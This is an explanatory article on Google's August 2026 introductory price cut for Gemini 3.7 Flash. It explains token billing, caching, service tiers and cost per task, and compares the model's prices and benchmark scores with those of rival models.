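# The Gemini 3.7 Flash price cut of August 2026

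## How the use of an AI model is priced

On 13 August 2026, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash and priced it at $0.75 for a million tokens of input and $3.75 for a million tokens of output. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, that is half the original price of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had come out three weeks earlier. The introductory price runs through 31 December 2026 and then doubles.

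Gemini is Google's family of AI models, and Flash is the fast, mid-priced line within it, above the cheaper Flash-Lite. Businesses that build on Flash use it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive responses. They pay by the amount of text that goes in and comes out, and the price is usually written as two numbers, here $0.75/$3.75, for input and output. These prices are easy to compare between models, but the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, which varies a lot between models, and on how much of the text it has processed before.

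### Tokens

A token is the unit of text that a model processes and generates, and the unit in which the provider bills. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a Gemini token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. A million tokens is therefore about six to eight novels of 100,000 words each. Images and audio are also counted in tokens, with 258 for a small image and 1,920 for a minute of audio. The input also includes the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every request and the descriptions of any tools the model may use, so even a one-word question can have a sizeable input. Different models also divide text into tokens differently, as explained in *Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and tracks their prices. The same page may be more tokens at one provider than at another, so a price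 per million tokens covers a slightly different amount of text at each.

Output tokens, which the model generates, cost more than input tokens, which the developer sends. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, they cost five times as much. The main technical reason for the difference is that a model can process a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time.

The reader never sees much of that output. Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers, and Google bills these thinking tokens at the output rate. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning, but they pay for the full reasoning. A 300-token answer that took 1,700 thinking tokens costs the same as a 2,000-token answer with no thinking. Developers can set the thinking level to low, medium or high, with medium as the default. They can't choose the "minimal" setting available in Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they have less room to reduce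 the thinking.

The share of the cost that comes from thinking tokens depends on the work. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which compares the costs of reasoning models across benchmarks, found that thinking tokens made up a median 94.7% of the cost of a run. Benchmark questions often have short prompts, so that figure is probably near the top of the range. Input tokens make up much more of the bill for a system that processes long inputs and produces little output.

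### The cost of a call

There is a third rate, for cached input. This is text that the provider has already processed in an earlier call and can reuse, and Google charges a tenth of the normal input rate for it: $0.075 per million tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash during the introductory period. The cost of a call, or of any number of calls added together, is then

cost = uncached input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate

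where output includes the thinking tokens. (Google charges separately for a few other things, such as web searches beyond a free allowance.)

A call with 20,000 input tokens (a long report and a question about it) and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.0225 if nothing is cached. The input costs 20,000 × $0.75 / 1,000,000 = $0.015, and the output costs 2,000 × $3.75 / 1,000,000 = $0.0075. Output accounts for a third of the cost, although it is only one eleventh of the tokens. If the developer then makes a second call of the same size and 16,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, that call costs $0.0117.

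*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same formula in units of the price of one uncached input token, which makes price cuts easier to analyse. Cost is then U + cC + pO, where U, C and O are the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of cached input and output tokens relative to uncached input. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, c is 0.1 and p is 5. Google halved all three rates together, so both values are the same at $0.75/$3.75 as at $1.50/$7.50. Any fixed bundle of tokens therefore costs exactly half as much at the introductory price, and a bill that falls by some other fraction reflects a change in the number or mix of tokens used.

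Google applies the cache discount automatically when a request hits the cache, with a minimum of 4,096 tokens for 3.7 Flash, but it doesn't guarantee a hit. It advises developers to put large, common material at the beginning of the prompt and to send similar requests close together in time. The material's position matters because this kind of cache can reuse text only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one.

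### Why agents read so much

The caching discount matters mainly because of agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many turns, calling tools and reading their results. Each turn is one call to the model, and no information carries over from one call to the next. The input for each turn therefore has to include the earlier turns, along with the original instructions, every file the agent has opened and every error message it has received. Google offers a mode in which its servers keep the history and the developer sends only the new message, but the earlier turns still count as input.

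An agent's history grows with each turn, and the model processes all of it again each time. If the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the prompt is 48,000 tokens long by turn 20, and the model has processed 580,000 tokens in total. By turn 40 the total is 1.96 million, so doubling the number of turns more than triples the tokens processed.

AI agents can take in far more tokens than they generate. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives figures for one deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its main model took in 15.31 billion prompt tokens, about 480,000 per request, and generated 20.2 million, a ratio of more than 700 to one. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, which made the bill 88.6% lower than the same tokens would have cost at the full input rate.

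Input and cached input make up most of an agent's tokens, but the evidence is mixed on whether they make up most of its cost. In the programming tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), run at low thinking effort, cached input was 89.9% of the tokens but only 26.8% of the spending, while output was 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the spending. Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they applied their formula to 8,058 recorded sessions of two commercial coding agents, where cached input was 61% of the cost and output 11%. Relative prices don't explain the difference, since both calculations price cached input at a tenth of the input rate and output at five times the input rate, as Gemini 3.7 Flash does. The mix of tokens does, because output was only about one token in 300 in the recorded sessions, calculated from the cost shares, compared with one in 28 in the programming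 tasks. Buyers therefore have to check their own logs to learn which of the three rates matters most for them.

Caching can also make it more expensive to shorten a prompt. An agent's prompt fills up with old tool results it no longer needs, and deleting them makes every later prompt shorter. But the text after a deletion no longer matches the cache, so the next call is charged full price for it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a developer deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them. With cached input at a tenth of the full price, each later call saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens, but the deletion adds a one-off charge equivalent to 4,500, which takes 45 more calls to recover. They also tested the common practice of hiding all but the latest ten tool results. Without a cache discount, this cut costs by 19% and 25% for two models. With the discount, it raised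 their costs by 116% and 87%.

### Paying to wait less

Google sells the same model at several levels of service. It introduced the flex and priority tiers in April 2026 (Loher and Harrirou, 2026, *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*), and the batch tier is older. The third column of the table shows the cost of the example call above, with 20,000 input and 2,000 output tokens, at each tier's introductory rates.

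| Tier | Price against the standard tier | Example call | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | $0.0225 | Seconds to minutes |
| Batch | Half | $0.01125 | Up to 24 hours |
| Flex | Half | $0.01125 | Target of 1 to 15 minutes |
| Priority | 80% more | $0.0405 | Seconds |

(The standard tier is a level of service. The standard price is the rate without a temporary discount, $1.50/$7.50 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.)

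With batch processing, the developer submits many requests at once and collects the results later. Google's *Batch API* gives a target of 24 hours, though most jobs finish much sooner. Batch processing suits work like labelling a million documents but not agents, because each turn depends on the previous result, so a 20-turn task could in principle take 20 days.

Flex has the same discount and a much shorter wait, but it runs on spare capacity. When other traffic surges, Google may drop flex requests, and the developer's software then has to detect the error and try again. Flex suits an agent that updates customer records overnight, since even at 15 minutes a turn, 20 turns take five hours. Google recommends priority for products like customer-support bots, whose users can't wait that long. Priority requests go to the front of the queue, and if a customer sends more of them than its limit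 allows, the excess runs at the standard tier instead of failing.

### Cost per task

A buyer mostly wants to know what it costs to get a job done. Cost per task is the total token bill for one task, over all its turns, and it can move quite differently from the price of a token. For simplicity, count only output:

- At $7.50 per million tokens, a model that uses 40,000 tokens on a task costs $0.30.
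- At $3.75 per million tokens, a model that uses 60,000 tokens on the same task costs $0.225.

The price has halved, but the bill has fallen by only a quarter because the new model needed more tokens. If it had needed 80,000, the bill would have stayed the same.

In August 2026, usage per task appears to have risen as the price per token fell. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model costs $0.40 per task at its high thinking level and introductory price, 30% less than Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the comparison is with 3.6 Flash at its launch price, as the wording suggests, the new model's usage per task was about 40% higher (0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4). The increase is clearer with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out on 2 September at the same $0.75/$3.75. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) puts its cost at $0.58 per task, about 40% more than 3.7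 Flash.

List prices are an even weaker guide to actual cost when comparing models from different providers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites 336 comparisons between models, and in about a third of them the model with the lower list price cost more to use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming tasks. Two of the models used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Even for the same model and task, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so any figure for cost per task is an average of runs that usually vary widely in cost.

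Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing the measure in June 2026, alongside a new version of its Intelligence Index, a composite score from a set of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs each model on all the benchmarks and multiplies the token counts reported by the provider by the provider's rates, with cached input at the cached rate. It then divides each benchmark's cost by its number of tasks and averages the results using the same weights as for the score. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it estimates the share of input that comes from the cache from continuing measurements of each model's typical hit rate, so the result is more an estimate of the cost of normal use than a record of one bill.

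The "tasks" here are a mixture. In the June version, three agentic benchmarks, one of which allows up to 250 turns per task, made up half the weight, and exam-style questions made up much of the rest. The $0.40 figure therefore doesn't predict what a particular user's workload will cost, but it is a fair way to compare models tested on the same mixture. Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the benchmarks, so scores and costs from August can't be compared with those from November.

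The firm also plots score against cost per task for every model. A model is on the chart's "Pareto frontier" if no other model scores at least as high for less money, or higher for the same money. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash at high thinking scored 56 for $0.40, just off the frontier because a rival model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 57 for the same amount. At medium thinking, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 53 for $0.26, which put it on the frontier. Without the discount, the medium level would have cost the standard $0.52 per task and been off the frontier, because Muse Spark 1.2 would have beaten it on both score and cost.

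## Prices of fast models from December 2025 to early August 2026

The price that Google halved in August 2026, $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, was high for a Flash model. Google had launched Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 at $0.50 and $3.00. It tripled the price of Flash in May 2026 and cut the output rate slightly in July. Rivals were cutting their own prices by then, and in early August a business could buy a model with the same benchmark score for a tenth or less of the cost per task.

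### The tripled price of May 2026

Google released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December 2025 at $0.50/$3.00. The developer Willison (2025), in *Gemini 3 Flash*, quotes Google's claim that it performed strongly at less than a quarter of the cost of Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model in the series. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) put it at half the cost of 3 Pro, probably because the new model used so many tokens. It needed about 160 million to run the Intelligence Index, more than twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the tokens were cheap enough that it was still the most cost-efficient model at its level.

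Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on 19 May 2026 at $1.50/$9.00, three times the price of Gemini 3 Flash for both input and output. It scored 55 on the version of the index then in use, nine points above Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the gain came from agentic work and from fewer invented answers. It was also about 70% faster, at over 280 output tokens a second. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that running the index on the new model cost $1,552, which was 5.5 times as much as for Gemini 3 Flash. It was also 75% more than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Pro's tokens cost a third more, at $2/$12.

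The tripled price accounts for a factor of three, so the remaining factor of almost 1.9 must come from the number of tokens. Output hardly changed, at 73 million tokens against 72 million, so the increase must be in input. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Willison, 2026) gives the exact totals, $278.26 and $1,551.60, which let us split each bill into output and input. In the table below, the cost of output is tokens times price, and the cost of input (cached input included) is the rest of the bill. The middle column shows what the new model's tokens would have cost at the old price.

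| Cost of running the index | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash at the old price | Gemini 3.5 Flash at its own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $216 | $219 | $657 |
| Input | $62 | $298 | $895 |
| Total | $278 | $517 | $1,552 |

The bill would have risen by 86% if only the token counts had changed, and by 200%, to $835, if only the price had changed. The price rise was therefore the larger factor, but spending on input would have risen almost fivefold even without it.

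Artificial Analysis attributes the extra input to more turns in the agentic tests. One of these, GDPval-AA, gives models realistic work tasks with web and command-line access. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI*, 3.5 Flash averaged 49 turns per task in this test, more than any other model tested, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 23. Because an agent's input includes its growing history, twice as many turns usually means well over twice as much input, which is how Flash came to cost more than Pro. Simpler work was probably affected much less. A business that used Flash to label documents, with one call per document, would have paid about three times as much as before if the answers stayed the same length.

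### Reactions to the rise

Willison saw the new price as part of a trend. OpenAI had doubled its price per token with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.46 times as much as its predecessor for the same text because it split the text into more tokens. Willison suspected that all three companies were testing how much their API customers would pay. The Decoder reported smaller increases in practice for the other two companies' models, of 50 to 90% for GPT-5.5, which needed fewer tokens than its predecessor, and 30 to 40% for Opus 4.7. Google's increase on the index was about 450%.

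The investor Tunguz estimated that Google's AI was tripling in price each year. He thought all three companies were raising prices because cash was tight while they spent record sums on infrastructure.

Some critics objected to the name more than the price. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, argued that Flash had become a mid-tier model, closer to Anthropic's Sonnet than to the smaller Haiku, and that the name no longer implied a clear cost advantage for agents. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Flash 3.5 is not a suitable replacement for Flash 3.0*, one user posted an analysis, apparently written by Gemini, that called the Flash name a decoy, on the grounds that Google had kept the name but dropped the cheap tier.

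Google preferred to compare Gemini 3.5 Flash with larger models. VentureBeat's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash can slash enterprise AI costs* (2026) reports Google's claim that the model had frontier-level capabilities at less than half the price of comparable models, and in some cases almost a third. Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash, eyes token cost, performance balance* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said companies were already using up their annual token budgets in May and suggested that they use a mix of Flash and other models.

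The index costs in Willison's post partly support Google's claim. GPT-5.5 cost $3,357 at its highest thinking level and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5,117, both more than twice as much as 3.5 Flash. But at medium thinking, GPT-5.5 cost $1,199, less than 3.5 Flash. Google's argument was reasonable for a business running everything on a frontier model at full effort, but it didn't apply to one that had built its product on Gemini 3 Flash.

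### Gemini 3.6 Flash and the new Flash-Lite

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July at $1.50/$7.50, which left the input price unchanged and cut the output price by a sixth. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) found no gain in intelligence, with both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash scoring 50. (3.5 Flash scored 55 in May on the version of the index used before June.) However, the average time per task fell from 2.7 minutes to 1.3, and the cost per task fell 15%, from $0.59 to $0.50. Artificial Analysis puts the fall in cost at about 18%, apparently by dividing the saving by the new cost.

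A 15% saving is about what the changes in output alone would produce. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports that 3.6 Flash used 17% fewer output tokens on the index. Combined with the lower price, that reduces spending on output by 31%. Output was 42% of the bill for 3.5 Flash in May, so this reduction would lower the total bill by 13%.

Google also claimed a reduction of up to 65% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks from the company Datacurve. This claim is sometimes given as a fall from 276,000 output tokens per task to 97,000, but neither number appears in the text of Google's announcement. The first matches Datacurve's leaderboard, *DeepSWE v1.1*, where 3.5 Flash at medium thinking averaged 276,000 output tokens. The second is consistent with Google's percentage, since a 65% reduction from 276,000 leaves about 97,000. The 65%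 figure is the largest reduction Google mentions, and nearly four times the average saving on the index.

The saving on output lowers the total cost of a task by a smaller percentage, because output was only about a third of that cost. A DeepSWE task cost $7.34 with 3.5 Flash, including $2.48 for 276,000 output tokens. At 97,000 tokens and the new price, output would cost $0.73, and if nothing else changed, the task would cost $5.58, or 24% less. The actual saving may have been larger, because Google reports that 3.6 Flash also takes fewer steps and makes fewer tool calls, which would reduce the input.

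On this benchmark, GPT-5.5 cost $7.23 per task, about the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it used only 46,000 output tokens and solved 67% of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 37%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 49%.

On the same day, Google raised the price of its cheapest line. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had come out in March at $0.25/$1.50, an eighth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*). Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, cost $0.30/$2.50. The new model scored 36, up from 25, and its cost per task was $0.09, up from $0.04.

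Artificial Analysis attributes the higher cost per task to the new prices, but its own figures suggest that they account for less than half of the increase. The new model generated an average of 13,000 output tokens per task, down from 20,000 with the old one, so output cost about three cents per task with either model. The cost of input per task must then have risen from about one cent to nearly six, although the price per input token rose by only a fifth. The new model was probably processing much more text in the agentic tests, as 3.5 Flash did in May.

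With Flash-Lite, Google partly addressed the complaints about 3.5 Flash. Google reports that Flash-Lite beat Gemini 3 Flash on many coding and agentic tests, including SWE-Bench Pro (54.2% against 49.6%), and recommended it to customers still using the older Flash models. At $0.30/$2.50, it was also cheaper than Gemini 3 Flash. A business that was happy with Gemini 3 Flash could get a comparable model for less by switching to Flash-Lite, as long as its agents didn't use many more tokens.

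### Rivals at lower prices

Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) described the July launch as part of a contest to offer the best model at the lowest price, amid a surge in the use of open-weight models. The parameters of these models are public, so any company can host them and compete on price. One of the most popular was DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) reported that it came out in April at $0.14/$0.28.

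V4 Flash was even cheaper for agents because of its low rate for cached input. DeepSeek charged $0.0028 per million tokens of cached input, which is 2% of its normal input rate, while Google charges 10% of its normal rate. The same tokens cost $0.15 with Gemini 3.6 Flash, more than 50 times as much.

V4 Flash was also a weaker model at first, scoring 40 on the Intelligence Index. The 31 July version scored 50, the same as Gemini 3.6 Flash. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives the new version's cost as $0.03 per task, compared with $0.50 for Google's model.

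Meta was one of two American companies that entered the same part of the market on 8 July. It had until then given its models away, and it opened its first paid API with Muse Spark 1.1. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) gives the price as $1.25/$4.25, at first in a public preview for developers in the United States. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the index. Muse Spark 1.2, which narrowly beat Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, had the same price, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*.

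The other was SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which released Grok 4.5 at $2/$6, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It replaced Grok 4.5 with the stronger Grok 4.6 on 12 August, the day before Gemini 3.7 Flash. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) puts the new model level with GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's largest model, on the Intelligence Index. Grok 4.6 still cost $2/$6, according to 9to5Mac, and a faster version cost twice as much.

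Output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens for Grok and five times as much for Gemini 3.6 Flash. If both models used the same number of tokens and nothing came from the cache, Gemini 3.6 Flash was cheaper when the input was more than three times as long as the output, and Grok was cheaper when the input was shorter than that.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the technical summary released with the model in July, compares it with OpenAI's Luna, Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Coding is one of the main uses of agents, and Flash solved the fewest DeepSWE coding tasks of the four, at 49%. Grok 4.5 and Sonnet 5 both solved 54%. Luna solved 67% and was cheaper than Flash for both input and output, at $1/$6. Flash did better at operating a computer through its screen and at finding information in long documents, where it beat all three.

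### OpenAI's cut of 30 July

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes on 26 June. Willison (2026) gives the original prices as $5/$30 for Sol, $2.50/$15 for the mid-range Terra and $1/$6 for Luna. Nine days after the launch of Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that Luna's price would fall by 80%, to $0.20/$1.20, and Terra's by 20%, to $2/$12. Sol's price didn't change. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that this cut came three weeks after launch, while such cuts often come months after.

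At the new price, Luna scored 51 on the index at $0.05 per task, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored one point lower and cost ten times as much. Luna's cached rate also fell by 80%, so the same tokens would have cost about $0.25 per task before the cut, half the cost of Gemini 3.6 Flash.

OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency. It reports that, in a human-led process, Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs the models, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. Experiments that Sol designed and ran also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate, together they reduce the cost by about 30%, which is enough to cover Terra's price cut but far short of Luna's. OpenAI also mentions years of earlier improvements but doesn't quantify them, so efficiency may explain more of the cuts than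 these two gains do.

Competition probably explains much of the rest. Woolf argues that no company cuts a price by 80% without outside pressure, and points to OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task. At its old price, Luna would have done worse on that chart than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two models. Axios also reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

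### Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek in August

Anthropic responded more cautiously, by cancelling a planned price increase. It had launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June at an introductory price of $2/$10, due to rise to $3/$15 on 1 September. The company made the introductory price permanent in a 10 August note added to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. Google announced its own introductory price three days later.

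Sonnet 5's list price is a third lower than Sonnet 4.6's $3/$15, but the same text comes to about 30% more tokens with the new model, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by Willison. Text that made up a million tokens with Sonnet 4.6 therefore costs about $2.60 as input and $13 as output with Sonnet 5, a saving of about 13%. If the planned increase had gone ahead, Sonnet 5 would have cost about 30% more than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text.

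DeepSeek, the cheapest of these companies, raised its prices. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that the company warned of the increase several days in advance, while demand for computing was outpacing supply. DeepSeek (2026) announced the new price structure on 13 August, the day Gemini 3.7 Flash came out, and it took effect on 16 August. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists V4 Flash at $0.44/$1.32 at peak times and $0.22/$0.66 at all others. V4 Pro rose from $0.435/$0.87 to $1.32/$3.96 at peak times and $0.66/$1.98 at all others.

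Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported an increase of more than four times, which is correct for V4 Flash's output price at peak times. Most customers outside Asia would have seen a smaller increase. The peak covers 35 of the 168 hours in a week, on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC. Those are office hours in China and evening or night in the United States. An American business using V4 Flash during its working day paid 57% more for input and about 2.4 times as much for output.

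Even at peak times, V4 Flash still cost much less than Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was priced at $0.75/$3.75. Luna now cost less than V4 Flash for uncached input at all hours and for output at peak times. V4 Flash was still cheaper for off-peak output and for cached input at all hours. Its cached input cost $0.014 or less per million tokens, compared with $0.02 for Luna.

### Prices on 12 August 2026

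The table lists the published prices on the day before Gemini 3.7 Flash came out, from the lowest input price to the highest. DeepSeek's price is from before the increase, and Gemini 3.6 Flash is at its launch price, which Google later discounted too. The two rows in italics are for comparison.

After the cut, Gemini 3.7 Flash's input price of $0.75 was still 50% higher than the $0.50 Google charged for Gemini 3 Flash eight months earlier, and almost four times Luna's $0.20. Its output price of $3.75 was 25% higher than Gemini 3 Flash's and about three times Luna's. But the cut brought both prices below those of Muse Spark, Grok and Sonnet.

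| Model | Company | Price (input/output) | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.14/$0.28 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.20/$1.20 | 30 July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | $0.30/$2.50 | 21 July 2026 |
| *Gemini 3 Flash, at launch* | Google | $0.50/$3.00 | 17 December 2025 |
| *Gemini 3.7 Flash, introductory price* | Google | $0.75/$3.75 | 13 August 2026 |
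| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $1.25/$4.25 | 8 July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | $1.50/$7.50 | 21 July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | $1.50/$9.00 | 19 May 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | $2.00/$6.00 | 12 August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2.00/$10.00 | 30 June 2026, permanent since 10 August |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $2.00/$12.00 | 30 July 2026 |

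## The 13 August 2026 price: what was cut, by how much and until when

On 13 August 2026, Google set the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75/$3.75 until 1 January 2027, when it doubles to $1.50/$7.50. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost that much when it came out in July. Google gave 3.6 Flash the same discount with the same end date, so the two models now cost the same per token, although some reports described the new one as half the price of the old one. Gemini 3.7 Flash uses more tokens at its highest thinking level, so a business that upgraded at that level probably saved 30 to 40% per task compared with July, rather than the 50% it would have saved by staying with 3.6 Flash.

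### The price list

The discount covers every paid tier, and every token price doubles on the same day. Google lists these prices for Gemini 3.7 Flash, per million tokens:

| Tier | Input/output to 31 December 2026 | Cached input | Input/output from 1 January 2027 | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.075 | $1.50/$7.50 | $0.15 |
| Batch | $0.375/$1.875 | $0.0375 | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.075 |
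| Flex | $0.375/$1.875 | $0.0375 | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.075 |
| Priority | $1.35/$6.75 | $0.135 | $2.70/$13.50 | $0.27 |

Batch and flex requests always cost half the standard rate, so a flex request in January will cost the same as a standard request in December.

Google also offers a free tier, with limited access and no charge for input or output. It uses content from free users, but not from paying customers, to improve its products. Human annotators may also review what free users send, according to Gupta's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a guide to the older model. The free tier is fine for trying out an idea, but a business with confidential documents would want to pay.

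Google also halved the price of cache storage, to $0.50 per million tokens per hour. At the standard tier, each reuse of a million stored tokens saves $0.675 on input, so storage saves money if the developer reuses the cache at least about every 80 minutes. This break-even interval will stay the same in January, when the storage price and the saving both double.

Google didn't discount web searches. After 5,000 free searches a month, shared across the Gemini 3 models, it charges $14 per 1,000, and a single request can trigger several. One search costs 1.4 cents, as much as about 18,700 input tokens at the introductory price. The total bill for an agent that searches a lot would therefore have fallen by less than half, even if the agent used the same number of tokens.

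The other Flash models on the list kept their old prices. Gemini 3.5 Flash still cost $1.50/$9.00, twice the newer models' input price and 2.4 times their output price. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stayed at $0.30/$2.50. In July, 3.6 Flash had cost five times as much as Flash-Lite for input and three times as much for output, and the discount reduced those ratios to 2.5 and 1.5. Customers who could wait for batch processing paid less for 3.7 Flash output than Flash-Lite's standard rate. Techzine points out that the cheapest full-size Flash was still Gemini 3 Flash, at $0.50/$3.00.

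The same discount applies to customers who buy through Google Cloud's Agent Platform. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, it also applies to CodeMender, Google's agent for fixing security flaws in code, when CodeMender runs on either of the two discounted models.

### The discount on Gemini 3.6 Flash

Google's price list has the same rates for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash at every tier, before and after 1 January. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* correctly notes that the new model is cheaper only than 3.6 Flash's original launch price. Google compared the new price with "the original 3.6 Flash cost", which is accurate but easy to misread. Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini 3.7 Flash Launched; Google Still Silent On Delayed Flagship Model*, for example, put the price at roughly half the cost of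 Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The discounts on 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash probably began together on 13 August, although PYMNTS suggests that Google cut the price of 3.6 Flash first and then released 3.7 Flash at the same rate. Google DeepMind listed 3.6 Flash at $1.50/$7.50 in July, with no mention of a discount. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported both offers in *谷歌推出Gemini 3.7 Flash模型，首发优惠价为原3.6 Flash的一半* (2026) and wrote that 3.6 Flash "will also" get the discount, which suggests that it was new.

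Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to Google's documentation, has no entry for a price cut between 21 July and 12 August. An edit to the pricing page on 11 August only added footnotes about search. The log is weak evidence against an earlier cut, because it omits the 3.6 Flash discount on 13 August. Still, PYMNTS gives no date for an earlier cut, and 13 August fits the other evidence.

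Agent Platform customers may have had less time to use the discount on 3.6 Flash. In early August, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gave 19 November as the date Agent Platform would stop supporting the model, six weeks before the end of the discount. Developers could still have access through the Gemini API after that.

### What buyers got for the price

Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the model card published with the release, refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture, training data and hardware. The new card attributes the improvement to better algorithms for reasoning and compares the model with three rivals. The table below gives the card's prices and some of its scores.

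| | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Sonnet 5 | Terra | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (August 2026) | $0.75/$3.75 | $0.75/$3.75 | $2.00/$10.00 | $2.00/$12.00 | $1.25/$4.25 |
| Intelligence Index | 56 | 52 | 55 | 57 | 57 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 65.3% | 48.6% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 54.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (production code) | 43.6% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 41.3% | – |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 30.4% | 17.0% | 10.7% | 23.6% | – |
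| GDP.pdf (complex documents) | 34.0% | 22.0% | 28.0% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (knowledge work, Elo rating) | 1525 | 1422 | 1598 | 1578 | 1628 |

3.7 Flash did much better than 3.6 Flash on work that takes many steps. It solved about a third more tasks on DeepSWE (Google's launch post lists 3.6 Flash at 49.0% instead of 48.6%, without explaining the difference) and completed nearly 80% more on AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis found something similar with its own version of AutomationBench, on which 3.7 Flash came first with 62.7%, ahead of the much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.2%. The new model improved little or not at all in some other areas, such as reading scientific charts, where the score without tools slipped from 85.2% to 84.5%.

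According to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash for coding, AI agent projects* (2026), Google said that the model beat comparable Anthropic and OpenAI models on nine benchmarks. The model card supports this claim, as Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than both Sonnet 5 and Terra on nine of the card's 17 benchmarks, although three of the leads were less than a percentage point.

It was weaker at knowledge work, scoring below all three rivals on GDPval-AA v2. It trailed Muse Spark by 103 Elo points, so Muse Spark's work would be expected to win about 64% of direct comparisons.

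Gemini 3.7 Flash was the cheapest of the four for both input and output. It cost 62.5% less than Sonnet 5, and the saving over Terra was slightly larger for output. The saving over Muse Spark was much smaller, at 12% for output, and will disappear in January unless Meta raises its price.

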